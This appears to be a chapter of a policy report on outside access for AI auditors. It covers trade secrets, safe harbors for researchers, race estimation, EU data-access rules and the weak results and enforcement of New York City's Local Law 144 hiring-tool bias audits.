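The people with the strongest reason to investigate an AI system often have the least access to it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical black-box investigator as a regulator or response team that arrives after something has gone wrong. The model's owner has the weights and training data, and the business that deploys the model has the logs and the instructions it was running under. In the hospital example, an outside regulator would need help from both the vendor and the chain.

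Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for developers of frontier models. They recommend that the leading companies soon move to the second, where auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

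*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, from queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Pairing access with information makes sense because an auditor who receives weights without the developer's code and documentation could spend weeks working out how to test them. But the proposal is about the safety and security of frontier models, so legislators who borrowed it for a hiring law would have to add a right to see applicants' records.

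An audit law should list the items the auditor gets, because labels such as "grey-box access" are ambiguous. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for a partial view of a model's workings, such as its probabilities, while *AI Forensics* uses it for logs and instructions without the weights. A vendor required to give "grey-box access" could choose whichever meaning revealed less.

### Trade secrets, security and legal risk

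Companies' first objection is that auditors will learn their trade secrets. Some laws make allowances for this. California's consumer privacy act, for example, doesn't require a business to divulge trade secrets under its section on risk assessments. According to Cen and Alur, the training procedure is arguably a developer's most valuable secret, and also where an auditor might find the cause of a bias.

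Financial auditors face a similar conflict, and they work under confidentiality clauses, agreed terms of engagement and penalties for misusing what they learn. Casper and colleagues suggest the same safeguards for AI audits. They add that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly hire one another's researchers.

Weights raise a separate problem, since a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to let an auditor study weights without taking them away:

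- The company can run her tests on its own servers and return only the results.
- She can develop the tests on a mock model before the company runs them on the real one.
- She can work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites.

Some test results could help an attacker reconstruct the weights, so the company and the auditor would need a way to settle disputes over particular requests. The security objection is much weaker for a résumé screener than for a frontier model, because stealing a screener would hurt its vendor but hardly endanger the public.

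Researchers who work without the company's consent have no contract to protect them. A company's terms of service may forbid automated queries or fictitious accounts, which are often the practical way to run a paired test. A researcher who breaks the terms risks being sued or losing her account. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of a New York University team that was studying political ads on the platform.

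Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers and developers create "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. A legislature could, for example, bar lawsuits against researchers who follow certain rules, and a company could promise not to suspend their accounts. The protection would cover only researchers who follow established best practices. It should also avoid a "liability gap", so a researcher who carelessly published applicants' names, for instance, should still be liable.

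The main limit of a safe harbor is that it protects people who already have some access but doesn't give anyone more. A professor could safely send fictitious résumés to a public job site, but she still couldn't test screening software that only employers can use, and she would learn nothing about real applicants.

### When the company doesn't know applicants' race

Records of real use are of little help if nobody recorded the applicants' race or sex, which is often the case. Court discovery may not supply such data either. Workday says that the data it gave the plaintiffs in *Mobley* do not include ages. An auditor can still run a paired test, but she can't get each group's selection rate from it.

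She can also estimate race from surnames and addresses, as Meta did when it measured who saw its housing ads. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two facts from census data:

probability of a race, given surname and area ∝ share of people with that surname who are of that race × share of that race who live in that area

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the auditor calculates the product for each race and scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's neighborhood. The products are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 67%. If the auditor labels everyone above 50% as Black, the auditor will mislabel about a third of applicants like this one.

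Errors in classifying applicants by race can hide a disparity. Suppose 1,000 White and 1,000 Black people apply and the tool passes 500 and 350 of them, for an impact ratio of 0.70. If the classification method mislabels a random 20% of each group as the other, the group labeled White contains 800 White and 200 Black applicants, of whom 470 pass. In the group labeled Black, 380 pass. The ratio rises to 0.81, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

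Errors that aren't random can exaggerate the disparity instead. Suppose the method labels every White applicant correctly but mistakes 200 Black applicants for White because they live in mostly White areas. If 100 of those 200 pass, perhaps because they also attended better-funded schools, then 250 of the 800 people labeled Black pass (31%), compared with 600 of the 1,200 labeled White (50%), and the ratio falls to about 0.63.

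The auditor could count the applicant in the earlier example as two-thirds Black and one-third White, which avoids the cutoff but still mixes the groups. The method also can't identify disabled applicants, and an auditor would have to infer sex from first names. Asking applicants on a form that recruiters can't see is usually better, even if some leave it blank. New York City's rules exclude these estimates from its bias audits.

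### The European Union's rules on sensitive data

European privacy law generally prohibits companies from using data on race, health, religion and a few other sensitive traits without a specific legal ground. Sex and age aren't on that list, so an employer can compare men and women under the ordinary rules. The EU's AI Act originally gave developers of high-risk systems limited permission to use data on the sensitive traits to detect and correct bias. That permission didn't cover employers that only used the systems.

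The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8 and in force since later that month, extended the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to developers and deployers of other AI. Its preamble explains that bias can also come from what a deployer does, and can arise in systems that the act doesn't class as high-risk. A hospital chain in the EU can therefore use its applicants' ethnicity to test its screening software, if it meets six conditions:

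1. No other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would do the job.
2. It limits reuse of the data and protects people's identities, for instance by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorized people can see the data, and the chain documents their access.
4. Other parties don't receive the data or get access to it.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
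6. It records why it needed the data.

The EU's data protection bodies advised in January that any such use should remain strictly necessary, according to National Law Review, and the final text keeps that requirement.

Read literally, the fourth condition lets the chain examine its own software but stops it from giving an outside auditor the applicants' ethnicity. The auditor could still write the calculation, have the chain's staff run it, and receive only the totals. The reviewer of Meta's housing ads also worked from totals, but an auditor who never sees the underlying records has more trouble spotting mistakes in them.

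The new rule also does not require deployers to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, but for the category that includes hiring software, this duty applies only from December 2, 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Standards bodies had published only one by then, on quality management.

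### Access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders stronger rights to examine the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million users there. These companies pay for yearly audits, which cover "systemic risks" such as discrimination. They must give auditors the relevant data and access to company premises, and answer their questions. Auditors must keep what they learn confidential, but the company publishes a report. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the published documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand".

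Researchers have two further routes to data, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that oversees most of these platforms. They can ask a company for public data, such as posts. For confidential data, a national regulator must first vet them. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, show that they need it to study a systemic risk, and publish their results free of charge. HAKOM, Croatia's regulator, says in *Verified Researchers and Data Access* that the company may then supply the data through an online interface or a secure environment.

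The second route has produced very little so far. The application portal opened on October 28, 2025, and the European Commission counted 49 applications by May 19, 2026. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports from a September conference talk that regulators had not approved any. In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), one team describes applying for TikTok data on the first day and waiting about 80 working days for a rejection. The application failed five of the seven conditions, including proof of independence and data security, although two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. Regulators have good reason to protect users' data, but few academics are likely to have time to apply repeatedly.

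Auditing through public data depends on the companies' cooperation. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted a plan from X, formerly Twitter, to meet its duties on transparency and researchers' access, and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

| EU rule | Who gets access | To what | Position in late 2026 |
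|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, audits | Auditor paid by the platform | Relevant data, premises and staff | Yearly reports under way |
| Digital Services Act, vetted researchers | Academics approved by a regulator | Confidential data needed for their project | No approvals by mid-September |
| AI Act, sensitive data | The developer or deployer itself | Race, health and similar data | In force since July |

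Most hiring software falls outside the Digital Services Act, because a screener that runs inside employers' own systems isn't a large online platform. But the act does now cover ChatGPT, a general chatbot, which the European Commission has designated as a very large search engine. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* gives the end of December 2026 as its compliance deadline. A vetted researcher could then ask OpenAI for confidential data to study whether ChatGPT gives women worse career advice, if she can persuade a regulator that such bias is a systemic risk.

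## What a bias-audit law achieved in New York City

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 5, 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that no other jurisdiction in the world had mandated such audits for commercial algorithms. An employer covered by the law must have an independent auditor examine its tool every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law is the main American test of compulsory bias audits, but its audits are weaker than those EPIC and its allies wanted because it sets no limit on bias.

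### Which tools the law covers

The City Council passed the law in late 2021 and left many of the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. Such a tool has to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Read broadly, that phrase could cover any score a recruiter looks at.

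The department read it narrowly. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets the test only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, for example by a recruiter

If an employer bases 40% of its decision on a software score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a work sample, the law covers the software. If the employer changes the weights to a third each, the score no longer outweighs either of the other criteria and the employer can argue that it needs no audit, even though the score will still decide many close cases. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can use the same model and only one may have to audit it. Each employer judges for itself whether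 it is covered, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that judgment.

The department took public comments on two drafts before it finalized the rule. Groves and colleagues studied those comments in 2024 and found, according to Gerchick and colleagues, that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool and the law's narrow focus on race and sex, which leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. But the department didn't give employers everything they wanted, since the final version widened the definition of machine learning and the other techniques the law covers.

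The hospital system NYU Langone asked the city to exempt health care, saying it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in one year. It objected mainly to having to notify applicants ten business days before using a tool, which it said would prolong staff shortages. Its comment is on the rule's official page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The final rule keeps the ten-day notice period but lets employers post the notice on their careers page, so a hospital with a standing notice there should not have to wait again for every vacancy.

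The notice has to explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available, but the rule doesn't require employers to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nevertheless describes this as a right to "opt out". An applicant who dislikes the published results may have no choice but to apply elsewhere. She also can't compare the tool with the recruiter who would otherwise read her résumé, because no law requires employers to publish figures on their recruiters' bias.

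### What an audit must report

For a tool that passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for each combination of the two, such as Asian women. The published summary must include the number of applicants in each category and the number whose race or sex is unknown. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still give the group's size and selection rate.

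The exemption for small groups has a statistical justification, since one additional selection can change a small group's impact ratio considerably. In one of the department's sample audits, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. But under the exemption, an employer that receives few applications from Native American women every year may never have to publish a ratio for them.

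Many tools score applicants instead of passing or rejecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor doesn't need to know the employer's cutoff, but this method can miss disparities among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio for getting an interview is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. Holistic AI, a firm that conducts these audits, warned the department before the rule was final that the measure could be misleading for some distributions of scores.

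No audit result counts as a failure under the law. In the department's second sample audit, of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The sample includes only 12 Asian women, so chance may explain part of the gap, but an employer that found the same ratio among thousands of applicants could also publish it and keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply, but a different agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's version of it.

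The city can fine employers only for missing or defective audits, publications and notices, at $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues note that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. They put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for a single continuing violation. A discrimination suit could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 might help someone bring one. An employer with a bad result therefore has a financial reason to publish nothing and risk the fine.

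### How many employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues measured compliance about five months after enforcement began. They had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures are surprisingly low for a city with so many large employers, but they don't show that the other 95% broke the law. An employer might not use a covered tool, or might have decided that its tool didn't meet the department's definition. It might have emailed its notices, or posted its audit on an obscure page. It might have received a bad result and hidden it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody without legal powers of investigation can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

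Gerchick and colleagues report that Wright and colleagues collected 13 audit reports published by employers, containing 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. That might mean that most hiring tools treat groups fairly equally, or that employers with worse results kept them private. The researchers think employers' discretion may explain part of the pattern.

### What the published audits contained

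Gerchick and colleagues continued the search until November 2024 and found 44 audit reports from 31 organizations. These contained 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. The team spent hundreds of hours finding and processing them, because the city keeps no central collection and employers post their audits in different places and formats. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers had to drop one report because it disappeared before they could verify their data from it.

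They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since much tracking software falls outside the law and some of the companies may not hire in New York. It still suggests that the law reached only a small part of the market.

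In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of individual ratios were above that line, and both figures can be right because each audit contains many ratios. The department's sample audits each contain 23, of which 20 are for groups other than the highest-scoring one. If each of those 20 had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 56% of audits (1 − 0.96²⁰) would have at least one low ratio. Real ratios aren't independent and the two samples differ, so this calculation is only illustrative. The 53% therefore doesn't mean that half the tools are biased, especially as many ratios come from small groups.

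All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparisons by sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues also sorted the results into sets, such as all the racial groups for one tool. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the White rate. The rest had no clear pattern.

More than half the audits (54%) also reported a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as the rule requires. These auditors used a different group as the baseline, which can change the result. If a tool selects 60% of Asian, 50% of White and 45% of Black applicants, the Black applicants' ratio is 0.75 under the city's definition but 0.90 if the auditor uses White applicants as the baseline.

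The data behind the ratios were often a bigger problem. The rule allows auditors to pool data from several employers, and an employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If an employer contributes 100 men and 100 women to a pool of 20,000 people, and its tool selects 50 of the men and 25 of the women, its own ratio is 0.5. But if the other employers' tools select 50% of men and 48% of women, the pooled ratio is about 0.96. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Several employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue had posted partly identical results, probably because their audits drew on the same analysis.

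When an employer has too little real data, the rule lets the auditor use "test data", and 16% of the reports did. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are about equal for every group no matter how the real tool behaves, so these audits provide no evidence about it. In another case the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

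Employers and vendors nonetheless presented the audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard for another tool marked every result green using only test data. One auditor stated whether tools "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which it had failed one. Critics of false assurance had predicted such claims, but nobody has measured whether applicants or recruiters believed them.

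### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The rule makes the auditor state how many there were, then leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are of unknown group, the true selection rate of any one group lies between two limits:

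selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

"Selected" and "applied" count only the people known to belong to the group. Both limits also count every applicant whose group is unknown as a member. The lower limit counts all of these applicants as rejected, and the upper limit counts them all as selected.

Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black, and another 50 applicants did not state their race. The Black selection rate could be as low as 40/150, or 0.27, and as high as 90/150, or 0.60. If the highest group's rate is 0.5, the published impact ratio is 0.8, but the true one could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. (A value above 1 means that Black applicants would be the highest group.)

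| What the auditor assumes or knows about the 50 unknown applicants | Black selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.27 to 0.60 | 0.53 to 1.20 |
| 10 of them are Black | 0.36 to 0.45 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| The tool selected 15 of them | 0.30 to 0.48 | 0.59 to 0.96 |

The assumption in the first row is very cautious, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge, because all 50 people are unlikely to belong to one group. Under that assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in their data could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28%, which is still substantial, when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. The second row matches this assumption if a fifth of the known applicants are Black. This assumption may be wrong too, since people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race.

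The third row doesn't rely on guessing anyone's race. The employer knows whether the tool selected each applicant whose race is unknown, so the auditor can rule out the most extreme cases. The ratio stays below 1 even at the upper limit, so Black applicants were selected at a lower rate than the top group, provided that group's rate really is 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring auditors to publish selection rates for applicants whose race is unknown, which would take almost no extra work.

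Other omissions were easier to avoid. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, though the rule requires it. In 62%, they couldn't identify the job. The audits often gave no version number, which made it hard to follow a tool over time. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the audit they replaced.

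In interviews by Groves and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues summarize, auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law was so open to interpretation that a dishonest company could pick the most flattering figures and still comply.

### How the city enforced the law

The department relied mostly on complaints, and it received only two about automated hiring tools in the period that state auditors later reviewed, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council that it had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach". She attributed the law's difficulties to the department's lack of expertise in AI or discrimination and to the previous administration,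 which had given it no new resources for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline pretending to have complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

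The state Comptroller's staff also repeated a department review of 32 companies. They found at least 17 potential violations where the department had found one problem. The potential violations involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results, and one company could account for several. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it decided whether companies had complied.

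The result reflects worse on the department because of how it chose the 32 companies. It took them from lists, compiled at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had already published audits and were presumably among the more cooperative employers. The review could not have included a company that used a covered tool but published no audit.

Sources disagree about how much the law itself limited the department's power to investigate. Wright and colleagues wrote that the department could not investigate without a complaint. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the department could act on its own initiative but rarely did. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, conducts audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings matches DLA Piper's.

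The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and closer review of published audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, so better handling of complaints will do little about employers that nobody knows to complain about. It also declined to study why so few people complained, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the state auditors had identified.

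The city's approach may have changed in 2026 under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. His commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran the FTC bureau that brought the Rite Aid case. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus that includes algorithmic decisions. In October Levine outlined an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Neither account describes a fine under Local Law 144, and in 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

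The official page for the rule shows only the version in effect since July 2023. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. In May, Council Member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office within the department. The office would take complaints and recommend enforcement but could not impose penalties.

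### Which failures come from this law

Several of the failures come from choices that the Council or the department could reverse. The city could require every employer that uses hiring software to register it, and require those that believe they are exempt to explain why. It could then tell whether an employer without an audit was claiming an exemption or had failed to comply. The city could also publish all audits on one website in a standard format, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. It could require audits to report each employer's own results alongside any pooled ones, and to give ratios at the cutoff the employer actually uses. Registration would add paperwork for employers with harmless software, but far less than an audit would.

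Other failures arise because a city wrote the law. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere, so the employer must arrange the audit, even though it usually can't see the vendor's model or training data. A state or Congress could put duties on the vendor as well.

Some problems would affect almost any bias audit, including missing data on race and sex, unreliable ratios for small groups and employers' fear of giving plaintiffs evidence. Lawmakers can reduce these problems but can't eliminate them. For example, they could require limits on missing data or offer some legal protection to employers that publish and then fix a disparity.

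The effect of the missing standard is harder to assess. New York's experience fits CAIDP's warning that audits need clear legal standards and enforceable remedies, but it doesn't prove that a standard would have been enough. An employer that can ignore the duty to publish a ratio without consequences could just as easily ignore a minimum ratio. The case for spending on enforcement is therefore at least as strong as the case for setting a minimum ratio.

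*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes the different approaches two states have since chosen. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating and required them to tell employees when they use AI, but it does not require an audit. Illinois therefore has a legal standard that New York's audit law lacks, but its law does not provide the figures that would help a worker prove a violation. Connecticut's rules, which take effect in October 2027, draw on New York's law but require a detailed notice instead of an audit. Courts there may consider an employer's testing for bias when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test without requiring them to.

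### Whether publishing results changes what companies do

Local Law 144 is supposed to work by making audit results public, so that job seekers can avoid tools with bad results and employers and vendors have a reason to improve those tools. Researchers can't tell whether this has happened, because no comparable figures exist from before the law, the published audits are few and self-selected, and a tool's results can change when the auditor uses different data. Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody can know whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor.

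Publicity has had clearer results elsewhere. The Gender Shades study of 2018 tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii identified the sex of people in photographs, and published the results under the companies' names. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test later that year for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were about 18 to 30 percentage points lower. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of about 31% and 23% for the same group.

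The researchers had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so they could not show how much the three named companies would have improved anyway. But the companies had good reason to respond, because anyone could compare their results. The researchers had tested them all on the same photographs, each with a known answer. The companies had not chosen to take part and could not withhold a bad score. In New York, by contrast, the employer decides whether its tool is covered, its auditor may use pooled or invented data, and a vendor whose tool does badly may never be compared with a better competitor.
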